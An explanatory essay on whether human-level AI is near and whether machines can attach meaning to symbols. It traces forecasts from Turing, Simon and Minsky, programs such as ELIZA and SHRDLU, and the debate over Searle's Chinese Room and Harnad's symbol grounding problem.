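# Whether Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Is Near, and What It Would Take for a Machine to Attach Meaning to Its Data

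## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have predicted such a machine since the mid-twentieth century. People also argue about whether a machine that handles symbols can mean anything by them. This is a separate question from whether AGI is near, though the two are easily confused.

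A hospital database holds the value 38.5 in a column headed "temp". On the disk, this value is a pattern of bits. A program compares it with another pattern, which a programmer stored as the limit for fever, say 38.0, and turns the entry red on a screen at the nurses' station. If somebody loads the wrong file and the column now contains European shoe sizes, where 38.5 is a valid size, the program does exactly the same thing and marks the shoe size as a fever.

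Almost none of what the nurse knows about the red figure is in the database. She knows that it is in degrees Celsius, that it belongs to the girl in bed 4, that the girl's forehead will feel hot, and that an infection is likely enough to be worth looking for. She also remembers that the girl was under two blankets when a colleague took the reading, so she may take it again. If the screen showed 385, she would assume a typing error, and if the unit were Fahrenheit, she would know that 38.5 is too cold for a living patient.

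What would it take for the program itself to know these things? A programmer could add a rule that rejects anything above 45, and the program would then catch the 385, though still by comparing one pattern with another. An engineer could connect a thermometer to the database, so that the entry follows the girl's temperature without anyone typing it. That seems closer, but an ordinary glass thermometer also follows her temperature, and few people credit it with knowledge. A stricter standard might require a machine that can do everything the nurse does with the figure, including walking over to the bed. An even stricter one might require the machine to have some experience of grasping what the figure means. People on all sides of the dispute switch between these standards.

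The question of timing is when, if ever, machines will match the full range of human abilities. The question of meaning is whether machines mean anything by their symbols or whether all the meaning belongs to the people who build and use them. Measuring what machines can do and how fast that changes can answer at least part of the first question. It is much less obvious that such measurements help with the second, since a computer can correctly display a fever reading in red whether or not anything in it understands what a fever is.

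### "Strong AI" and AGI

Much of the confusion between the two questions comes from the word "strong". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not dispute. Neither term describes how much a machine can do. Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man and a burnt hamburger. Strong AI would be true if that program really understood its stories, even if AGI were still far off, and it might be false even if a machine could do every job that a person can do at a desk.

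Other writers, including the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, adopted "strong AI" as another name for AGI, and "weak AI" now often means a program built for a single task. A writer who says strong AI is impossible may therefore be denying either Searle's thesis or the possibility of AGI. In Searle's Chinese Room argument, a man who doesn't know Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. The argument is about understanding and sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. It is safer to use "strong AI" only for Searle's thesis and "AGI" for the claim about ability.

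The meaning of AGI has changed too. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. As robots continued to struggle with physical objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Under that definition, an AGI would have to manage the girl's chart without ever needing to touch her. Definitions still compete, but the usual ones concern ability. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a grading scheme in 2023 that deliberately considers what a system does and not how it does it.

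### Meaning, grounding and understanding

*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by their form. Comparing 38.5 with 38.0 is purely syntactic. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean, such as degrees, this patient or a fever. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) defines a symbol system as one whose rules operate only on the shapes of its tokens, but which can be systematically interpreted as a whole. Databases are useful because the machine can process the symbols by shape alone and the staff can read the results as temperatures.

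*Reference* is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. The entry 38.5 refers to one girl's body temperature at one moment. Harnad (2024) distinguishes reference from meaning when he corrects the language model GPT-4 in a dialogue in *Language Writ Large*. In his usage, a word like "cat" has a referent, but only a proposition has a meaning, because only a proposition can be true or false. By that standard, "38.5" alone has no meaning, but "the girl in bed 4 has a temperature of 38.5" does. Many writers use "meaning" more loosely, to cover reference too. Philosophers also use the term "intentionality", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as the feature of being about something. The term has no special connection to intending.

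*Derived meaning* is meaning that outside interpreters give to a symbol. The database entry has derived meaning, as would the same figure on a paper chart. Harnad compares it to the meaning of the words in a book, which comes from people's heads. *Intrinsic meaning* is meaning that a state has for or within the system itself, so it would remain if every nurse and programmer disappeared. In an example from Searle that is close to the hospital's, someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer and it prints "4" without knowing that "4" means 4. Searle claims that the symbols have no interpretation at all as far as the machine is concerned, not just that the machine lacks some further fact about them.

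*Grounding* is the connection that is supposed to supply intrinsic meaning, and Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine could come to have it. The word has since spread to other things. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, sort its uses into five, and the hospital has a case of each:

- Referential grounding would make an internal state be about the girl's temperature.
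- Sensorimotor grounding would tie the word "fever" to the machine's own perception and action, for instance to readings from a heat sensor in a robot's hand.
- Relational grounding ties words to other words, as a medical dictionary ties "fever" to "temperature".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, as when a doctor on the telephone asks, "38.5 under the arm?"
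- Epistemic grounding ties an expression to a store of facts, and the hospital database is one.

The two philosophers hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, though Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor. They argue that a sensorimotor link connects one internal representation to another, such as one 38.5 to another from the robot's heat sensor, but doesn't explain how the second refers to anything in the world.

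*Understanding* is the hardest term to define. It includes at least the nurse's ability to draw conclusions from the figure, doubt it, explain it and act on it. Harnad distinguishes this ability from the feeling of understanding, such as what it feels like to understand that the cat is on the mat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might think a program could create understanding without consciousness.

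Grounding also does not guarantee understanding. In a later post about their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a system can have internal states with content and still have no mind, understanding or consciousness. In a comment on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more causal complexity changes nothing in principle. His example supports the distinction between tracking something and understanding it, but it does not settle whether a system that understands nothing can have states that are about the world. It also raises an awkward question, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks directly: what does referential grounding gain us if it is not evidence of understanding? According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), critics tend to combine separate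 complaints about meaning, grounding and communicative intention into one broad claim that the models understand nothing.

### How a language model works

The current dispute is mostly about language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units whose connection strengths (its parameters) change during training. The program first cuts text into tokens, such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks; "38.5" might become "38", "." and "5". The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In the Transformer, the design behind most of these models, a mechanism called attention lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, so that "38" after "temperature" gets a different vector from "38" after "aged". From the vectors the network computes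 a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. If it gave "5" a probability of 0.20 after "her temperature is 38.", the penalty is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms), and raising the probability to 0.25 cuts the penalty to about 1.39. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has more than 100 billion parameters, and Coelho Mollo and Millière put the training text of such models at hundreds of billions of words. To write, the program picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

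A network with only this training continues text and will not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further on feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the ones they prefer more probable. A computer can replace the human judges when it can verify the answer, as with a sum or code. The aims include helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. Accuracy differs from plausibility. If thousands of web pages wrongly claimed that any child with a temperature of 38.5°C needs antibiotics, training on next-token prediction would make a model likely to repeat the claim, but a competent medical rater would mark it down.

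Nobody writes a fever rule into a language model, but a good one, asked about 38.5 on a child's chart, will produce a fair part of what the nurse knows, quite possibly with a warning about blankets. Its vectors also aren't arbitrary labels like the entries in the column, because tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors close together. But the network still derived those vectors from text, so we can again ask Harnad's question of whether anything in the machine is about a fever, or only about how people write the word.

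### Four answers and the premise that links them

AGI may be near or far, and the machines in question may be grounded or ungrounded. All four combinations are at least coherent.

A person can hold "near and grounded" by accepting two separate claims. The first is a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI may outperform people at a wide array of important tasks in as little as a year or two, as reported in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). The second is Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that some language models already refer to the world. Someone who holds "near and ungrounded" accepts only the forecast, which Searle's position allows. "Far and grounded" sounds odder, but Millière's remarks show how someone could hold it. When Scienceline asked him what AGI still needs, he mentioned continual learning (going on learning without forgetting) and learning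 from few examples. He gave no date, and neither ability concerns reference. A thoroughgoing sceptic holds "far and ungrounded".

Many of these sceptics, and some of their opponents, rely on the premise that general competence requires grounding, though they seldom state it. If the premise is true, anyone who shows that language models are ungrounded has also shown that they will never be AGI. Any generally competent machine would also have to be grounded, so test scores would be evidence about meaning. Neither conclusion follows without the premise. Of the four combinations, the premise rules out only a generally competent machine that means nothing by its symbols.

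As early as 1990, Harnad suggested that a lack of grounding might explain why symbolic programs had had such limited success with human-scale abilities. Mitchell told Scienceline about a more recent failure of competence, involving Teslas that kept braking at the same spot, where a billboard showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. This is the same kind of error as the shoe-size one, but it does not show that missing grounding was the cause. The cars had cameras and brakes, so they did not lack a connection to perception and action, and the article attributes the braking to the system having seen nothing similar in training.

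On the other side, Searle thought that a system could have human capacities "in some realm" with no intentionality at all, and gave his desk adding machine as an example. An adding machine is far from generally competent. Language models are a harder case, and Harnad's view of them departs somewhat from his earlier paper. He still denies that they understand and says they lack direct sensorimotor grounding, but he admits surprise at how much they can do. Part of his explanation is that words in a text have an indirect grounding, which depends on the direct grounding of the people who use them. If that is right, a machine can do some things with only indirect grounding, and nobody has shown what the limit is.

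How plausible the premise is depends heavily on how its terms are defined. If grounding means sensorimotor grounding and competence includes putting a thermometer under the girl's arm, the premise is true almost by definition, because the job takes sensors and motors. If grounding means felt understanding, it is hard to see what could support the premise, since Harnad himself finds it unclear why doing everything people do would require anything beyond the capacity to do things. The version worth testing, which lies between these, is that a machine whose internal states do not refer to the world will fail at some ordinary desk work that a competent person would get right. That claim is contested, and the programs and experiments that follow, from the 1950s to 2026, test it.

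## 1950–1979: first forecasts and first programs that seemed to understand

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made the best-known early forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he deliberately set aside the question of meaning. He thought "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Since the interrogator sees only text, the game measures what a machine can do with words, whether or not it means anything by them.

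Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would then have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Turing offered this only as a guess about the year 2000, but many later accounts treat misleading the interrogator 30 per cent of the time as a pass mark for thinking.

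Turing put the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day at about 165,000 binary digits, so he expected capacity to grow about 6,000-fold. The 10⁹ binary digits he forecast equal 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a home computer in 2000. He was right about the hardware, but the programs took longer, and language models did not pass tests close to his until the 2020s.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

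Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, expected faster progress. In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the talk's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Simon also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date.

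Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. One, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems, and another learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. He admitted that there were still very few successful examples. His ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When a professor asked for the source of the chess prediction, Simon added in his e-mailed reply, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test.

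Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of these predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face services. This softens the forecast only partly, because comparative advantage concerns who does a job relatively more cheaply, and Simon made no exceptions in his sentence about what machines could technically do.

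Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A third quotation is much more doubtful. Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in Life magazine, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser shows that the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerates what the robot could do. The 1967 sentence is Minsky's own, but by 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

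In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive growth of machine intelligence would come in 1978, sixteen years away. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimate of the wait had grown to twenty-four years.

### ELIZA: conversation by template

While these forecasts were circulating, a very simple program was persuading some people that it understood them. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a system at MIT that held typed conversations in English. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research into how people and machines converse, though people often call it the first chatbot. The rules for a conversation are in a separate file called a script, and the famous script imitates a psychotherapist.

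When a user types "You are very helpful", ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords, finds "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". The keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into parts. In Weizenbaum's example, the first template is (0 I remind you of 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It doesn't fit, so ELIZA tries the next one, (0 I are 0), which fits and cuts the sentence into an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful". ELIZA then takes one of that template's reassembly rules, (What makes you think I am 4), replaces the 4 with the fourth part and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the template fits, ELIZA uses the next reassembly rule in the list, so the user is slower to notice a pattern.

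This procedure does not depend on what "helpful" means, so the same steps would turn "You are very Celsius" into "What makes you think I am very Celsius". If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes returns to something the user mentioned earlier.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume that the question has a purpose, and will credit the therapist with knowledge that the patient supplied. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers. He called this a striking form of Turing's test. It was easier than Turing's version because Turing's interrogator tries to expose the machine, while ELIZA's users mostly wanted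 to have a conversation.

Weizenbaum didn't think ELIZA understood anything. He wrote that one of the main objectives in using it so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought the better test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it had been told, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told.

### SHRDLU: a word tied to a table

Terry Winograd tried to build a program that could pass that sort of test, at least on one subject (*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, 1971). His program, SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT, had a vocabulary of about 200 words. It discussed a table of toy blocks and moved them with a robot arm. The arm and table were simulated (*SHRDLU the Robot*), and the user watched them on a screen.

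One of the commands Winograd gave SHRDLU was "Pick up a big red block." It looks up each word in a dictionary, and its grammar program recognises a command followed by a description of an object. As it analyses each phrase, it checks whether the phrase makes sense. SHRDLU stores the scene as a list of statements. For one object, they record that it is a block, that it is red, how large it is, where it stands and what is on top of it. The dictionary entry for "block" leads to the same label used in these statements, so the program can search the list for an object marked as a block, as red and as big enough.

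Suppose SHRDLU finds B1, with a green block on top. Small programs about the physics of the table then work backwards from the goal. To lift B1, SHRDLU must clear its top, so it first finds a free space for the green block. *Winograd's SHRDLU* describes this preliminary step for a similar command. The program then changes the stored positions, shows the arm moving on the screen, and prints "OK". Because it records its actions and goals, it can then answer questions about what it did and why.

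By Weizenbaum's standard, SHRDLU was a large advance on ELIZA, because it drew valid conclusions from what a person told it, and "block" had a fixed role in its planning. But nothing connected the program's list of statements to real objects. If Winograd had put a wooden block on his desk, no statement would have changed. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the programmer had set the words to correspond to features of virtual objects. The same list, with the same labels, could have described crates in a warehouse, and the program would have run exactly as before. Likewise, in the hospital database, the program treated a shoe size exactly as it treated a temperature.

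SHRDLU handled ambiguous words in the same way. It could be told that a "block" is a physical object and a "bloc" a political one, and use this to choose the right sense of "supports" in "The red block supports the pyramid" and "The red bloc supports Egypt." The program treated "physical" and "political" as two more labels. Winograd stressed that the language programs did not depend on toy blocks and that people had adapted them to other uses. But someone still had to write down the relevant knowledge for each new subject first, and people already disagreed about how much knowledge that might be.

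### The box in the pen

The dispute began with machine translation. In 1960 the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field himself, published an argument that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which John looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader sees at once that the pen is a playpen. A translator into French has to see it too, because French has different words for a playpen and a writing pen.

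Grammar can't settle which kind of pen is meant, since "The ink was in the pen" has the same structure as "The box was in the pen" but calls for the other meaning. No simple rule about the neighbouring words settles it either. Readers understand the sentence because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and that a thing must be smaller than whatever contains it. A programmer could add those facts, but the next sentence would need different ones. Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine a universal encyclopedia but dismissed the idea as fantasy, because the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite.

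Events seemed to bear him out. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites. In Winograd's summary, every project had met the same obstacle, which was that the computer didn't understand what the text was about. In his own example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second, and a reader needs to know something about councilmen to see this.

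Current language models usually get such sentences right. A good one, asked about John's toy box, will answer that the pen is a playpen and give the sizes as the reason. That sentence is so famous that a model could be recalling the answer, but models have also done well on a broader test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues turned Winograd's example into a test of many similar sentence pairs, and by 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had a language model that answered about 90 per cent of them correctly. They warned that models can exploit accidental word associations in such tests, so the score overstates how much knowledge went into the answers.

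Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct sense of a word takes knowledge of the world, or something that serves the same purpose. But his conclusion has not held up well, because he assumed that people would have to supply the facts one by one, and a network trained on enough text picks up a great many of them without anyone listing them. We can conclude little from this about whether the network's states refer to playpens, since Bar-Hillel's argument was about having the facts and he left open how symbols come to refer to anything.

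### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, thought that even a complete list of facts would not be enough. He argued this in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and at greater length in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Part of Dreyfus's objection concerns relevance. The nurse looking at 38.5 remembers the blankets and ignores the colour of the curtains. A programmer could write a rule for checking the blankets, but the machine would then need to know when the rule applies, since blankets don't matter if the thermometer is broken. If the programmer added a rule about broken thermometers, the machine would need to know when that one applies too, and so on. Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body and purposes, and some things stand out as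 relevant before they reason about it.

Dreyfus made a similar point about skill. Chess programs of the 1960s worked through possible moves one by one. He argued that a strong player first notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then works through moves. If that sense of the whole position does not consist in following rules, adding more rules will not reproduce it, and early success with simple problems is not evidence of progress towards human-level intelligence. Dreyfus compared claiming such progress to climbing a tree and claiming to be getting closer to the moon.

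Turing had already answered a version of this. He wrote that people may have no complete set of rules to consult, but their behaviour may still obey laws, and a machine could in principle imitate anything that does. Simon had answered it in the 1957 talk, claiming that programmers could already give a large computer intuition and insight by using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a rebuttal accusing Dreyfus of a series of fallacies. Dreyfus had also mocked the standard of chess programs, and in 1967 the MIT program Mac Hack beat him at chess.

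The game showed that Dreyfus was a modest chess player and that programs were improving, but it did not test his account of how masters play. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers, but when he read the 1965 report, he found that its criticisms were largely correct and that the field had hardly answered them. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers programmed with explicit rules, not machines that learn their skills from examples. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different design, one that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Today's neural networks run on digital computers, but nobody writes their skills down as rules, so their success counts against Dreyfus's wording more than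 against his argument.

### The Lighthill report and the failed forecasts

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's science funding body. He found that the field had fallen far short of its promises and gave as a main reason the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means considering about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means more than 2 trillion. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail completely on a slightly larger one. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the start and that much of their work was about avoiding it. The British government still ended support for AI research in all but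 two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

The forecasts had failed by then or were about to, but their failure supports only limited conclusions. Many early researchers believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. That inference failed when Deep Blue played great chess but could do almost nothing else. This should worry anyone who now reasons from one impressive ability to all the others. The forecasters also assumed that people could write down what a machine needed to know, and on this point Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had the stronger argument.

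A missed date is weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen, or that forecasts based on other methods will miss too. The sample is also small, since only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, and most early papers in the field gave no dates. People who expected slow progress had less reason to say so.

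A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion in and near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 per cent answered within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. The first forecast had proved wrong by 1992 and the second, on any demanding definition, by 2022. The largest group's forecast, which is rarely quoted, has not yet been proved wrong.

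## 1980–1990: the Chinese Room and the symbol grounding problem

By the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs understood a little English. Schank's group at Yale gave its story program "scripts", stored outlines of what usually happens in places such as restaurants, where a customer orders, eats, pays and leaves a tip. Given a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out, the program could use the restaurant script to infer that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so. Weizenbaum had proposed valid inference of this kind as the better test of understanding. Searle accepted that the program drew the inferences but denied that it understood any of the story.

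### Searle's room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and sending certain characters back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the rules a program and the characters he sends back answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while all he knows about the Chinese is that when "squiggle squiggle" comes in, he sends out "squoggle squoggle".

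Other writers had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The students learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle's version has only one person, who can tell us what he understands.

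The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, running a certain program is enough to produce an understanding of Chinese, whatever runs it.
2. Searle could run that program by hand.
3. He would still understand no Chinese.
4. If he understands no Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
5. Therefore, running the program is not enough, and strong AI is false.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the room contains nobody else, but much of the later dispute is about it.

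### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply deny premise 4. They say that the man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules, notes and stored characters understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and do all the steps in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still not understand Chinese, or even know which word means "hamburger". Searle added that if taking in information, processing it and giving out a result were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

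The memorising man is less decisive than he looks. Jack Copeland, a philosopher whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve one. A part of a person can therefore do something that the person can't, and "he doesn't understand" does not imply "nothing in him understands". David Cole adds that the questions might include "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answer would not describe Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands that conversation, it is someone with other memories and beliefs, so asking Searle whether he understands settles nothing. (Cole also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, which gives this line of reply a lot of space.)

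Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, dismisses the idea of a second mind in Searle's head as a far-fetched way to save a theory. The idea is implausible, but Searle's argument needs premise 4 to be true, and the memorising man doesn't prove it. Searle was right, though, that his opponents had given no independent reason to believe that the system understands. They could point only to its good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

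Our intuitions may also be a poor guide here, because the room works so slowly. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a man doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks anything so slow isn't intelligent, but Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, that would show nothing about our ability to understand our own languages.

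Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Harnad replied that slow electromagnetic waves are the same thing as light, only below the range that eyes can detect, and that there is no reason to expect symbol manipulation to turn into understanding at some particular speed. He is right that nobody has found such a speed, but the Churchlands only need the weaker point that a slow, simplified version of a process can mislead us about the process itself.

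### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the robot reply accept all four premises and the conclusion that a program is not enough, but they think a program connected to the world in the right way might be. They would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see a hamburger and pick it up.

Searle answered by imagining himself in his room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs. He would go on matching shapes as before without knowing this, so Searle concluded that the sensors supply only more symbols.

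Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the view that thinking is computation, agreed with Searle about the original room but rejected this step. He thought that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between camera and symbol, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* relates the robot reply to causal theories of reference, which say that a word refers to a thing because of the causal connections between them. If such a theory is correct, it doesn't matter what the man knows. In the hospital, a clerk could copy thermometer readings into the database without knowing that they were temperatures, and the entries would still follow the girl's temperature.

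Tracking a temperature may not be enough to refer to it, and Fodor admitted that nobody knew which causal connections were enough for reference. But Searle's robot example does not show that every causal connection would fail. His answer works only if meaning has to be apparent to a conscious subject. Searle believed that it does, but many philosophers of language did not.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Searle thought this an odd proposal from AI researchers, since the appeal of their theory was that they could explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagined a man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

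The man at the valves obviously doesn't understand Chinese, so supporters of this reply must deny premise 4 for this program. Searle can no longer support the premise by reporting what he would understand. Instead, he relies on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand anything, and a similar intuition would count against brains. Kurzweil made this point by noting that brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

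Searle also answered that the program copies the wrong thing: it reproduces the pattern of nerve firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states. A simulated rainstorm gets no one wet, and simulated lactation produces no milk. But a computer that simulates an adding machine does give correct sums, so for the comparison to help him, Searle needs to show that understanding is more like wetness than like adding.

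Searle thought that brains are machines that think, and that understanding might not be limited to living things. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could also produce thought, and the answer might be yes for Martians. But he never said which property of neurons matters, so nobody can check whether a chip has it. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a consequence of Searle's view. If surgeons replaced your brain cells one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, you would go on talking exactly as before, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it, and neither you nor anyone else would notice.

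In 1984 Searle restated his case without the Chinese Room, arguing that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content, so programs alone are not enough for minds. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this by arguing that recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form alone is not enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe. His point was that running a program, like baking a cake, is a physical process, even if the written program is only symbols.

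Searle could reply that a recipe requires flour, whereas the same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or on a man with a pencil. If the program alone produces understanding, the understanding must come from what these systems share, which is a pattern of causes and effects. Claiming that this pattern is not enough brings us back to premise 4.

### The other-minds reply

Supporters of the other-minds reply argue that our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behavior, so to be consistent, we should accept that a computer that behaves the same way understands it too. They dispute premise 4, claiming that the people outside the room already have the best evidence anyone ever gets that something inside it understands.

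Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do. He argued that the behaviour could occur without the understanding. He agreed that if he met a robot that acted just like a person, he would assume it had a mind, but only until he learned that a program produced everything it did.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves Searle with no good way to find out whether an unfamiliar creature understands anything. He said that we judge dogs and apes by their behaviour and by their being made of much the same stuff as we are. A talkative alien with a different chemistry would meet only the first test. To judge the alien, Searle would need to know which differences matter, and he could not specify them.

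Harnad uses the same difficulty to explain why the room is such a clever argument. Normally, no one can find out whether another body has a mind without being that body. Strong AI allows an exception. If understanding comes from the program alone, anything that runs the program must have it, so Searle can run the program himself and report what it is like. But he can report only on his own understanding, and defenders of the systems reply claim that the whole system understands, not Searle.

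### Harnad's dictionary

In a summary of his earlier paper "Minds, Machines and Searle", Harnad lists the three beliefs that Searle attacked: that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant, and that the Turing test is decisive. Harnad gave up the first, and the third for any test conducted entirely in text. Unlike Searle, he didn't turn to biology. In his 1990 paper, he holds that a theory of the mind has to explain what people can do before it matters whether the theory resembles a brain.

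Searle asks whether running a program is enough to have a mind, and answers no. Harnad instead asks how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own, and he thinks this problem can be solved.

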